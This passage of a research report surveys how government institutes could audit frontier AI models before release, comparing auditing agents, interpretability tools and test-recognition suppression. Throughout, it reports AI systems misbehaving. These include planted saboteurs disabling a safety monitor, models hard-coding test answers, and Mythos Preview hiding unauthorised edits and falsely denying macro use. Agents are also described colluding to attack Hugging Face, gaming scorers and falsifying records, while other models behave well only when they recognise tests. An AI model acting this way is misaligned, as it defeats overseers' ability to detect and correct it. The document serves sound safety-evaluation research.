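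The researchers therefore trained all the models to conceal their behaviour. Half of each group learned from replies with the confessions edited out. The other half had stricter training that also penalised the original confessions, which cut the confession rate to 2% or less.

The investigating agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target and set its system prompt, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. The comparison took 11,648 runs, with 16 per model in each set-up.

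The most successful tools made the model produce text outside its usual role as an assistant. Text completion gives it unformatted text to continue, user sampling has it write the user's next message, and prefilling supplies the first words of its reply. Each tool had a basic version, which the agent ran one prompt at a time, and a bulk version, in which another language model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at once.

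| Extra tool | Success rate across all 56 models |
|---|---|
| Bulk text completion | 58.0% |
| Bulk user sampling | 53.2% |
| Bulk prefilling | 51.6% |
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Basic versions of the same three tools | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, a tool that simulates conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The five white-box tools were a sparse autoencoder (SAE), two kinds of steering, the logit lens and an activation oracle. The logit lens converts activations from an intermediate layer into the words they would predict if they came from the last layer. The activation oracle is a separate language model trained to describe activations in plain language. None of the five matched the bulk tools overall, and how much they helped depended on how the target model was trained.

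| How the target learned its behaviour | Concealment training | Average effect of the white-box tools, compared with chat only |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Ordinary | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Ordinary | Almost none, at about 34% |
| Documents | Stricter | Success fell by 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stricter | Success fell by 3.8 points |

This may explain why Anthropic's earlier agent benefited more from interpretability. The model it audited had learned about its objective from documents, the kind of training that left the AuditBench models easiest to audit. The earlier agent could also search the training data, which the AuditBench agent could not do.

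The SAE clearly helped in one case. A document-trained model with ordinary concealment training expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. With chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. With the SAE, it saw features related to AI governance and regulation, questioned the model about policy, and succeeded in 8 runs. But it succeeded in 14 runs with the activation oracle, 15 with bulk prefilling, and 15 with bulk text completion.

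No white-box tool revealed the model's favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers. The agent found it through bulk user sampling, in which the model writes many messages as if it were a user. This worked in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained version, both with ordinary concealment training. In these messages the model often claimed to work at Anthropic, so the agent compared how it treated people from different AI companies.

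The comparison may underestimate what interpretability can do, because three of the white-box tools (the SAE, the logit lens and the activation oracle) returned results only for the same 50 general prompts. The agent couldn't use them to examine a conversation it had just had, whereas a specialist with white-box access would have run the SAE on any conversation that looked suspicious. If none of the 50 prompts mentioned Anthropic, the features behind the favouritism may never have been active. Goodfire had trained the SAE on the original Llama, so the SAE may also have lacked features that appeared during the later training.

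### Why a useful tool may not help an agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also ran each tool without an agent. A language model that had been told the planted behaviour judged whether the tool's results pointed to it. Some tools did well on this test but didn't help the agent, a difference the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

Sometimes the agent didn't use the tool enough. In two-thirds of the runs where basic text completion was available, the agent never used it. With prefilling, it often supplied an opening the model would probably have written anyway. The bulk versions avoided this by generating varied prompts automatically, which is probably the main reason they did so much better than the basic ones.

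Other tools distracted the agent. With Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as usual, and in half of the runs where it read the summaries, it used those questions to check ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. The summaries did help it identify models that defer to users who are wrong, which it did in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using chat alone. But the number of runs in which it found a concern for animal welfare fell from 60 to 37. Steering towards honesty was worse, because steered models often made false confessions of misbehaviour, which the agent spent its time investigating.

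The agent also had trouble turning evidence into the right hypothesis. When given an impossible programming problem, one model wrote code that recognised the test cases and returned the expected answers. The SAE results included a closely related feature, for "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and didn't check whether the model was cheating on tests.

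These failures suggest that agents can't yet replace the specialists who prepare the tools. The raw SAE output was too long and noisy for the agent to use, so the researchers filtered it. They took the 50 strongest features for each token, had a language model discard those concerned only with grammar and formatting, and kept the tokens whose remaining features had a common theme. They tuned these filters on 12 models set aside for the purpose. An institute could do similar work on open models before a testing period starts, but the filters might need adjusting for the new model.

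### One person and one agent, with two hours for five models

In January 2026 Anthropic had an agent and an expert work together on models closer to those an institute would test. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They made five models from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and trained only three of them to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code.

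Petri tested the models with the same settings as Anthropic's real pre-release audits. One language model played the user and simulated the tools, and other models scored the resulting transcripts. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 scenarios, presumably for each model. Sam Bowman, who reviews the results in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to judge all five models. He classified all five correctly, with more than 97% confidence that the saboteurs were sabotaging Anthropic and less than 50% for each harmless model.

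The automated part of the audit caught only one of the three saboteurs by itself. It flagged the other two in individual transcripts, but that evidence didn't show up in its overall report or average scores. This can easily happen when misbehaviour is rare. If 21 of 2,100 transcripts contained clear sabotage and scored 10 instead of 3, the average would rise by only 0.07, which ordinary variation could hide.

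Bowman found most of the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Reading all 2,100 at ten minutes each would have taken 350 hours. Because he sorted them first, he needed an average of 24 minutes per model, not counting Petri's running time. Using agents this way is much more plausible in a three-day window than a fully automated audit, as long as the institute has someone with similar experience to judge the transcripts.

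But the sabotaging models were easier to catch because nobody had trained them to hide what they were doing. When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, one model made the monitor's detection functions return empty results. Another wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. A model that made only small, deniable mistakes, or that behaved well whenever it recognised a test, might have gone undetected.

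The two harmless models, however, may have made the task harder than a real audit. They misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models, so their scores were close to those of the subtler saboteurs. Treutlein and colleagues say that if the harmless models had behaved as well as the released Sonnet 4.5, the scores alone would have been enough to identify all three saboteurs. An institute that compares a new model with its well-behaved predecessor might therefore find the scores more informative than Bowman did.

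Bowman also missed a clue that he could have found with text completion. When the researchers gave one saboteur the words "The next time I'm deployed" to continue, it wrote that it planned to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors. The test takes few enough resources to run on every new model, but testers need a way to send the model text outside the normal chat format.

An institute would have to ask for this in advance. Prefilling, for example, which lets an auditor write part of a reply for the model to continue, is no longer a standard feature of commercial models. Of the models that Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) audited for *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, only Claude Haiku 4.5 allowed it. Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash did not. A developer can presumably allow prefilling for an institute without revealing weights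 or activations, so it should be easier to negotiate than white-box access.

### What black-box audits cost

Ahlqvist and colleagues, some of whom work at UK AISI, also give detailed figures on the computation that automated black-box audits use. They wanted to make Petri's simulations harder for a model to recognise as tests. At each turn, their software writes four versions of the auditor's next action. A copy of the tested model criticises each version and explains how to make it look more like ordinary use. The auditor revises it, and the process repeats once. The copy then chooses the most realistic version. This takes 32 calls to language models per turn, compared with two in an ordinary Petri audit.

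To measure realism, they showed a copy of the tested model pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and counted how often it ranked the audit as more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would pick the audit half the time.

| Tested model | Ordinary audit: cost | Ordinary audit: ranked as more realistic | Refined audit: cost | Refined audit: ranked as more realistic |
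|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.93 | 10% | $19.20 | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $1.44 | 2% | $33.80 | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | $1.53 | 1% | $28.00 | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $0.83 | 14% | $23.90 | 23% |

The costs given for the refined audits assume efficient reuse of text the models have already processed. The researchers' software did this poorly, so each refined audit actually cost about $38 for Sonnet and $79 for Opus.

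The refinement experiments cost about $160,000 and covered roughly 7,300 audits, including audits with the different versions of the method that the researchers compared. About $91,000 went on producing the transcripts and $59,000 on measuring their realism, while most of the rest paid for scoring the transcripts again. The researchers spent another $44,000 testing a second technique, which runs the model inside real coding software. The published results therefore cost about $200,000 altogether, far more than auditing one model would.

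At these rates, 2,100 ordinary audits, the same number as in the sabotage game, would cost about $1,700 to $3,200, close to the $1,900 estimated earlier for training a small SAE on the example model. The same number of refined audits would cost $40,000 to $71,000. UK AISI could afford that for an important model, but it would be a noticeable expense for US CAISI.

The developer's server capacity might limit an institute more than cost does. In a refined audit, 20 of the 32 calls per turn go to the tested model or a copy of it. At 30 turns per audit, 2,100 audits would need up to 1.26 million calls to the unreleased model, or almost five per second for three days. An institute with little time could use refined audits only for the scenarios where realism matters most.

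Longer audits can also be a better use of the money than refined ones. For three of the models, Ahlqvist and colleagues spent a similar amount on longer audits that let the auditor go back and try different approaches. The worst behaviour these audits found was more concerning than in the refined audits, but the transcripts were less realistic. An institute looking for any sign of a hidden objective might prefer the longer audits, while one that suspects a model of behaving well only under test has more reason to pay for realism. Even the refined audits of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were judged less realistic than real transcripts in more than nine comparisons out of ten.

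Refinement can also change what an audit tests. Realistic auditors strayed from their assigned scenarios, especially when testing GPT-5.5. In ordinary audits, much of GPT-5.5's concerning behaviour was drastic action, such as emailing a regulator after it saw evidence of wrongdoing and had nobody inside the company to contact. The refined audits rarely created that situation, so GPT-5.5 looked better on average. When testing Sonnet, the realistic auditors more often hid a harmful request in routine work, and Sonnet was more likely to go along with it.

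### From planted behaviours to a frontier model

In all these games, the researchers had planted the behaviour deliberately. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which also measures tools by how much they help an agent, notes that results can vary greatly with how a model was trained, and that it is unclear whether the benefits carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. AuditBench supports this concern. Averaged across the tools, the agent identified 51.3% of behaviours in document-trained models with ordinary concealment training, but only 22.2% in conversation-trained models with stricter concealment training. Both groups used the same underlying model and the same 14 behaviours, so the difference in training alone more than halved the success rate.

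The ranking of the tools changed as well. Bulk text completion succeeded 86.6% of the time on the easiest group of models. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points, and 9 of the 12 made the agent less successful. An institute that chose its tools by testing them on the easiest group could have been badly misled.

A frontier model that hasn't been deliberately given a hidden behaviour might be even harder to audit. Narrow training of the kind used in AuditBench changes a small, easily interpreted part of a model's activations, while an objective acquired over months of general training could be spread more widely. The AuditBench agent also started from the premise that there was a hidden behaviour to find, and it could make ten guesses. Because every target had a hidden behaviour, the benchmark can't measure how often the agent would report one in a model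 that had none. A real evaluator has to decide whether there is anything to report, and the team in the sandbagging game made most of its mistakes in that decision.

There are also reasons to expect better results in practice. Haiku 4.5 was a small model, and more capable agents may use the same tools more effectively. AuditBench tested one tool at a time, but an institute can combine several and put an experienced person in charge of the agents. However, the models being audited are improving too, including at recognising audits.

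As with circuit tracing, the value of a clean result depends on how often the method would find a real problem. A clean result would lower a 10% suspicion of a hidden objective to about 1.5% if the audit detects such objectives 86.6% of the time, but only to 8% if it detects them 22.2% of the time. Nobody currently knows which detection rate is closer for a new frontier model, so a clean result shouldn't carry much weight in a release decision.

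Planted behaviours are more useful for ruling out methods than for confirming that they work. If an audit misses a simple planted behaviour, there is little reason to trust it to find a subtler one that developed naturally. An institute could ask a developer to prepare several altered copies of the new model, mix them with unaltered ones, and let the institute audit them without knowing which is which. The unaltered copies would show how often the institute's methods raise false alarms.

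Training the example model for such a test would take only about 2.5 GPU-hours per copy, assuming 6,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each. The developer's staff would still have to write the scenarios and check that the copies misbehave as intended, preferably before the testing window opens. The institute would then have to spend some of its limited time auditing copies that nobody plans to release.

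## Anthropic's internal examinations of its models before release

Anthropic does not have to negotiate for access to its own models, and it can build tools for a model that is still in training. Its internal audits therefore show what interpretability adds before a launch when access and tools are already in place. The first audit examined Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes it as, to Anthropic's knowledge, the first examination of a frontier model's internals before release.

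### What changed inside Sonnet 4.5

The researchers began with the open-ended question of what had changed inside the model during post-training, the stage in which a developer turns a text predictor into an assistant. They trained an SAE on the middle layer of one snapshot from this stage and checked that it worked about as well on other snapshots. Then they ran the same texts through an early snapshot and the final model, and ranked the SAE's features by how much stronger they had become.

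Several features for fake or fictional content were among the ten that had strengthened most on scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, but they hardly changed on ordinary documents. One responds to false statements and invented terms, and another to machine-generated filler text. Two features for harmful or misaligned AI characters had weakened on the tempting scenarios, which Anthropic took as a sign that some of the model's improvement was genuine.

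One of the listed features is number 1,016,802, so the SAE probably had more than a million features. Training an SAE of that size on 15 billion tokens would take about 4,100 GPU-hours for the example model, or 64 hours on 64 GPUs. An institute that had to train one would use almost all of a three-day window. Anthropic could train the SAE during post-training and apply it to the final model.

The researchers also used a cheaper method, logit diff amplification, which exaggerates the differences between two versions of a model. At each token, it replaces the new model's scores with

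new scores + α × (new scores − old scores)

Setting α to 0 gives the new model unchanged, while setting it to 1 further raises the probability of anything the new model is more likely to write than the old one. When Anthropic amplified the differences between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4, the resulting answers described scenarios as tests more often than Sonnet 4.5's did, and often earlier in the answer. The method uses next-token scores and no activations, so an institute with grey-box access to a new model and its predecessor could try it if the developer's interface let it combine the scores as the text is generated.

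UK AISI had found that Sonnet 4.5 was not unusually good at recognising tests when asked to. Anthropic explains the difference by saying that the model could probably recognise tests early in post-training, and that this recognition later became more prominent in its processing.

### Suppressing the recognition of tests

Sonnet 4.5 sometimes mentioned that it was being tested, which made its good behaviour harder to interpret. It rarely did anything harmful in those transcripts, so it might have behaved well in others because it recognised the test without saying so. To check, the researchers weakened 14 directions in its activations that might represent this recognition and observed how the model behaved.

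| How the researchers found the directions | What the directions represent |
|---|---|
| SAE features that grew during post-training | Fake or suspicious content; fictional content; machine-generated text; rationalism and AI safety |
| SAE features found in other ways, for example because they were active when the model mentioned a test | Surreal content; fantasy and fiction; hypothetical content; imagination and illusions; tests from fate or God; living in a simulation or dream |
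| Differences between two contrasting prompts | Fictional or real scenario; hypothetical or current situation; testing or conversation; testing or no description |

For the last group, the researchers ran a pair of short prompts, such as one announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real scenario, and subtracted the activations at the final token. To suppress a direction v, they changed the activations h at every token to

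h′ = h − s × v

where s sets the strength. If s is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the model writes nonsense. The researchers adjusted it by trial and error to get the largest visible effect without much loss of coherence.

| Test | Unmodified: mentioned being tested | Unmodified: misaligned actions | One direction suppressed: misaligned actions | Sonnet 4: misaligned actions |
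|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations, 100 prompts | Over 80% | 0 | 0 to 8–9%, depending on the direction | About 11% |
| Research sabotage, 50 prompts | 100% | 0 | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 | Not given |

In the 100 invented scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave, suppressing any of the 14 directions made it mention tests less often, but suppressing only some of them made it misbehave. Most of the resulting misbehavior rates were either zero or between 1% and 5%. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten randomly chosen SAE features at the same strength as the other SAE features. This reduced mentions of tests by less and produced no misaligned actions, which makes it unlikely that just any sufficiently strong disturbance would have had the same effect.

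The control is less informative about the four directions from contrasting prompts, because Anthropic did not scale those to the same length as the SAE features. A suppressed direction might have represented ethical behaviour as well as recognition of a test. Anthropic considers this less likely, since the contrasting prompts don't mention good or bad conduct. It is more concerned that suppressing the direction may have impaired the model's reasoning. In one scenario, the model could delete evidence that it had passed a company's secrets to students. The unmodified model refused and did not mention a test. With the "testing or conversation" direction suppressed, it did its routine tasks and then deleted the files without discussing whether it should.

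The researchers also checked whether the features mattered when left unaltered. They took 1,000 responses from the earlier snapshot and excluded those that mentioned a test. In the rest, the strength of the four features that had grown during training predicted misaligned behaviour only slightly better than chance. The features therefore explain only a small part of why the snapshot behaved well in some responses and badly in others.

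Suppression also increased concerning behaviour in 50 longer automated audits, though never above the level of Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1. Most of the increase came from the model going along with harmful instructions. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5 improved on some evaluations only partly because it recognised them as tests. It found no evidence of sophisticated strategic deception, but acknowledged that its experiments could have missed it. It recommended that white-box audits become standard in pre-release testing.

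The 8–9% is the highest of 14 results, on scenarios designed to tempt the model, at a strength chosen to make effects visible, so it is not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave outside a test. It does show that a score of 0 out of 100 depended partly on something that would be absent in real use.

Anthropic's account of these experiments gives no figures for staff, days or computing, but the computing was probably modest. Suppose an institute tested the 14 directions and ten random ones, each at five strengths, on 100 prompts. If each of the 12,000 responses took 2,000 tokens, the example model would need a little over three GPU-hours at its bulk reading speed, and perhaps several times that in practice. The directions from contrasting prompts require no SAE, so an institute with white-box access could compute them on the first day. It would spend most of its time choosing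 strengths and reading the responses. If suppression raised the true rate of misbehaviour to 1%, the institute would also need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing even one case.

### Models that describe activations in words

Someone still has to work out what an SAE's features mean. An activation oracle, one of the tools in AuditBench, avoids that step by describing activations in plain language. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build one.

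An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study with a small set of extra trained weights. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, after the second layer, software adds a recorded set of activations v to the oracle's own activations h, scaled to the same length:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The oracle then answers the question in ordinary text. Karvonen and colleagues trained it on about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about a system prompt the oracle couldn't see, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement was true. In the rest, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the recorded tokens.

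Training an oracle took 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 for one with 70 billion. Each question after that requires only a short prompt and a short answer. The oracles also worked on fine-tuned copies of the original models without further training, which would help an institute that receives a late checkpoint. However, each copy had learned one narrow behaviour, and a developer's last weeks of training change a model in many more ways.

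The most serious problem is wrong answers. When Karvonen and colleagues tested an oracle on models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it, the oracle named the word only 21% of the time, though the best earlier interpretability method reached 4%. Nobody had trained the oracle to express doubt, so it often gave an answer even when it had little evidence.

An oracle can also answer correctly by reconstructing the nearby text from the activations, in which case an evaluator could have learned as much by reading the transcript. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, designed training questions to discourage this. They had a language model split a chain of thought in two and write a question about the second part that was hard to answer from the text of the first. Together with three other changes, this raised the oracle's score on their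 own benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance, but the oracle still frequently made things up.

Asking the same question several times helps testers identify correct answers. On the secret-word task, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers and kept only the cases in which at least eight agreed, 94.3% were right, but this excluded four-fifths of the cases. Agreement doesn't protect against an error that the oracle makes every time. Some of the oracles answered "no" to most yes-or-no questions. On a test for sycophancy, this kept one oracle's accuracy at 50%, although the difference between its scores for "yes" and "no" gave an AUROC of 0.83. Testers should therefore ask for the scores as well as the answers.

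As with SAEs, a probe is the better choice when an institute has labelled examples. Bauer and colleagues trained their oracle further on particular tasks, but it consistently failed to beat simple linear probes. They recommend oracles for complicated, open-ended questions, such as why a model abandoned a line of reasoning, and expect them to be most useful for models that do much of their computation without writing it down. GPT-6 Astra may be a step towards such models.

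### Training a decoder without questions

In May 2026 Anthropic researchers published a tool that doesn't need questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. One, the verbaliser, receives the activations h for a single token and writes a description z. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to recover the activations. Training minimises

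‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

so the verbaliser has to put as much information about h as it can into a few hundred words. Unlike an SAE, which has to describe everything with a fixed list of features, it can write whatever fits.

This objective doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. In early experiments, some runs produced garbled text that the reconstructor could still use. The researchers now first train both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which keeps the descriptions in plain English. To check for hidden codes, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructor did almost as well afterwards, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

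The decoders still make false claims at a substantial rate, and further training didn't reduce it. They tend to get themes right but details wrong. One decoder correctly identified the subject of a text on Korean history but named a source that the text didn't mention. Claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more often true, but the researchers could test this pattern only for claims about the input, which can be compared with the transcript. The claims that matter most to a safety evaluator, such as a claim that the model suspects it is being tested, can't be checked against the transcript.

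Researchers can check a description indirectly by editing it and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes to match. In one experiment, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a system prompt that rewarded even numbers, and it almost always answered with one even though the user had asked for an odd number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the decoder's description, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference between the two to the model's own activations. Opus 4.6 then gave odd numbers much more often. In a similar experiment with the planned rhyme in a poem, the edit worked about half the time.

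The table extends the published training costs to the example model in proportion to the number of parameters.

| | Activation oracle | Natural language autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Published training cost | 90 GPU-hours for 70 billion parameters | 576 GPU-hours for 27 billion parameters, excluding the initial training on summaries |
| Example model | About 130 GPU-hours | About 2,100 GPU-hours |
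| On 64 GPUs | 2 hours | 33 hours |
| Output | A short answer about one or more tokens | About 500 tokens for each token examined |
| Typical error | A guess suggested by the question | False details in a plausible description |

The computation the decoder requires limits how much text an evaluator can examine. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to decode every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. An institute could instead decode 50 tokens from each of 3,000 transcripts, which would take at least ten GPU-hours for the example model. A person who spent a minute reading each of the resulting 150,000 descriptions would need 2,500 hours, so another language model would have to do most of the reading.

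Preparing a decoder early may be feasible. The researchers usually build their decoders from early snapshots of a Claude model and report that these seem to transfer well to other versions, though they haven't studied this carefully. They also warn that training a decoder for a frontier model may take too much time and computing power to be practical, and they don't say how much the Claude decoders required.

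Earlier agents could not reliably identify the objective of Anthropic's hidden-objective model without searching the training data. Agents that could use the decoder identified it without that search, while a general-purpose SAE did not reliably help. This is encouraging for institutes without access to training data, but the researchers already knew from earlier work which layer to decode. The output of a decoder trained on a later layer mentioned some of the model's odd habits but never the objective behind them.

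### From Opus 4.6 to Opus 5

Anthropic used an early form of these decoders, along with SAEs and attribution graphs, to examine Opus 4.6 before releasing it in February 2026. Most of the work started from strange behaviour found in other tests. For example, early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The decoder's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model answered, and even before the most obvious clue in the question, the word "vodka". This led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English but not the answers. They later found such examples in the data. An institute could have formed the same suspicion but would have had no way to confirm it.

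In another case, a tool gave Opus 4.6 the wrong answer to a sum, 492 instead of 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The decoder suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that, and an attribution graph supported this. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to mislead anyone.

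Anthropic also repeated the suppression experiment on Opus 4.6, adding a set of biology questions to the tests, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). This extends the method from testing for misbehaviour to testing capability, since a model that scored better when it no longer recognised a test might have been sandbagging.

These examinations affected what Anthropic was willing to claim. Opus 4.6 talked less about being tested, but *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* quotes a passage in which the company called this drop "confounded", because the model often seemed able to recognise tests without mentioning them. The decoder study later found the same pattern. It sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the model as aware of being tested if the description of any of those tokens referred to a test. By this measure, the model was aware in more than 5% of transcripts in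 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten it had never mentioned a test.

The measure is fairly crude. If the decoder wrongly mentioned a test in one description out of 1,000, the measure would flag about 5% of transcripts by chance. It flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. In one blackmail scenario it missed cases, flagging fewer transcripts than the number in which the model openly mentioned a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use it to compare evaluations, not to estimate how often a model believes it is being tested.

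Interpretability seems to have had less influence on the formal decision about safeguards. Anthropic lists automated evaluations, uplift trials, red-teaming and outside assessments among the evidence for that decision, but not its white-box work. To rule out the most worrying level of research ability, it relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought Opus 4.6 could fully replace an entry-level researcher. Interpretability's smaller role is reasonable, since the decision concerns what a model can do and white-box work is more relevant to whether the model would misuse its abilities.

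The next major audit was of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Section 4a*, an online summary of the system card, describes a 24-hour testing period before Anthropic made the model available internally. Specialists in alignment, interpretability and security ran about 12 assessments in parallel. They found no coherent misaligned goals, but they missed the model's most concerning behaviours. The team had full access and tools built in advance, so a similar result from an outside institute after three days would deserve caution.

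Some of those behaviours were very rare. According to the Substack author kenhuangus, early versions of Mythos Preview did something they appeared to recognise as forbidden and then tried to hide it in fewer than 0.001% of interactions. One version found a way to edit files without permission and kept the edits out of the change history. At that rate, an evaluator who ran 1,000 ordinary interactions would have at most a 1% chance of seeing one case. Once Anthropic had found the incidents, it examined the activations and saw that features related to concealment and avoiding suspicion were active. *White-Box Interpretability*, another summary, lists "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" among the features in the SAE that Anthropic used.

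Anthropic told Mythos Preview to complete a task without macros, which are short automated scripts. The model used one anyway and added a line to its code claiming that it hadn't. A decoder's descriptions referred to misleading a grader, although the model had written nothing about one. Anthropic also began to monitor activations across a large number of transcripts from the model's training, according to its card. An outside institute could hardly repeat this search in a short window, even if it had the transcripts.

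Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after it published the Mythos Preview card, and used the same white-box methods again. The short gap would have made it difficult to develop new ones. The suppression experiment increased deceptive behaviour more than it had in earlier models, and the company had not fully resolved the finding when it released the model, according to allthings.how. Anthropic had also asked Mythos Preview to review a draft of the assessment, and the review pointed out that the authors had worked under time pressure.

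The unresolved finding does not seem to have changed the overall rating. In the card for the next model, Opus 4.8, Anthropic kept the risk judgement it had given Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7: "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview" (quoted in *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of the card). Interpretability could therefore lead Anthropic to publish a doubt without delaying the release.

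In June Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that interpretability methods indicated the model was aware at the time that they were transgressive. This makes ignorance a less likely explanation and suggests a different remedy, since explaining a rule to a model that already recognises it won't improve its behaviour much. A month later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties.

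### Using a developer's own instruments

A government institute could benefit from these tools without receiving activations or weights. Most simply, the developer could run a version of the model with its recognition of tests suppressed and let the institute repeat its behavioural tests on it. UK AISI already had a set of sabotage scenarios for Opus 4.6, so a second round would have needed mainly computing and time to read the results. The institute could also ask for a version with a random direction suppressed, without being told which version was which. If misbehaviour rose only when recognition of tests was suppressed, it would be hard to dismiss the rise as an effect of disturbing the model.

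The developer would still choose the directions and the strength. With a weak setting, almost any model would pass. An institute could guard against this by asking for results at several strengths, including one at which the model's writing starts to deteriorate, and by checking that the model talks about tests less. It could also supply its own pairs of contrasting prompts and have the developer derive directions from them, which takes almost no computing.

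Decoders are harder to share safely. If the developer ran the decoder for the institute, the institute would have to reveal its test material, as it would with a probe that the developer runs, but it could partly check the text it got back. It could count the decoder's false claims about the institute's transcripts. It could also mix real conversations with simulated ones to see whether the decoder mentions tests more often in the simulated ones. These checks would not show that a particular description of the model's thinking was correct.

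Even an honest developer makes choices that affect the results of such a tool. The choice of layer determined whether the decoder found the hidden objective, and an institute that received descriptions from the wrong layer wouldn't notice a problem. Researchers at Anthropic also relabelled some of the important SAE features by hand. These decisions were probably sensible, but an outsider who sees only the result can't tell how different choices would have changed it. An institute should therefore ask which layer the developer used, how it labelled the features, and what results it got from any settings it tried and rejected.

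Claude models also do much of the evaluating. Anthropic trained its decoders, which are copies of Claude, on summaries written by a Claude model, and Claude models grade the decoders' descriptions. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card* argues that agreement among evaluators from the same family may reflect shared assumptions. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1* similarly criticizes how little people supervised the process. An institute could fairly cheaply address part of this problem by having another company's model, or its own staff, grade a sample of the descriptions.

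Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and decoders for several open models, with an interface on Neuronpedia, and Karvonen and colleagues released their oracles. An institute's staff could practise with these and measure their error rates on planted behaviours. But the institute can't assume that every developer will offer the same tools. OpenAI said it was still investigating activation monitoring for Astra, and Google's probes on Gemini look for misuse by users. To compare models from all three companies, an institute would need at least one method it can apply itself. Directions from contrasting prompts would probably require the fewest resources.

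## Outside evaluators working on a developer's premises

Outside evaluators could get closer to the access Anthropic's own researchers have if they worked in the developer's offices. Three investigators worked in OpenAI's offices for six days in the summer of 2026. Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to host evaluators for longer.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they learned about the attack during three visits to OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth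 about $400,000.

The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI asked for the last one. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate.

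They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were unintentionally impossible and aimed to trick the program that scored their work. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 were seeking information about the scorer or access to it. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents also falsified the record of some of their own commands, though only in small tests.

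All of this came from conversations with nine OpenAI researchers and from text, mainly the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' chains of thought. None of the main analyses that Wijk and colleagues list used activations. Recording activations would have required running the model again, and OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model behind about 95% of the agents. The investigators couldn't ask it new questions either.

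Activations would probably have added little on most of the seven questions, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. They might have helped investigate concealment. The investigators found only rare and weak reasoning about evading human detection, but a model might not write such reasoning down. With a working copy of the model, they could have run the transcripts through it again and applied a deception probe. If the transcripts averaged 3 million tokens, this would take about 540 GPU-hours for the example model, or eight and a half hours on 64 GPUs. The true figure would be higher because very long texts need extra computation. The team would also have needed a probe that worked on agents' transcripts, which is harder to get than the GPUs.

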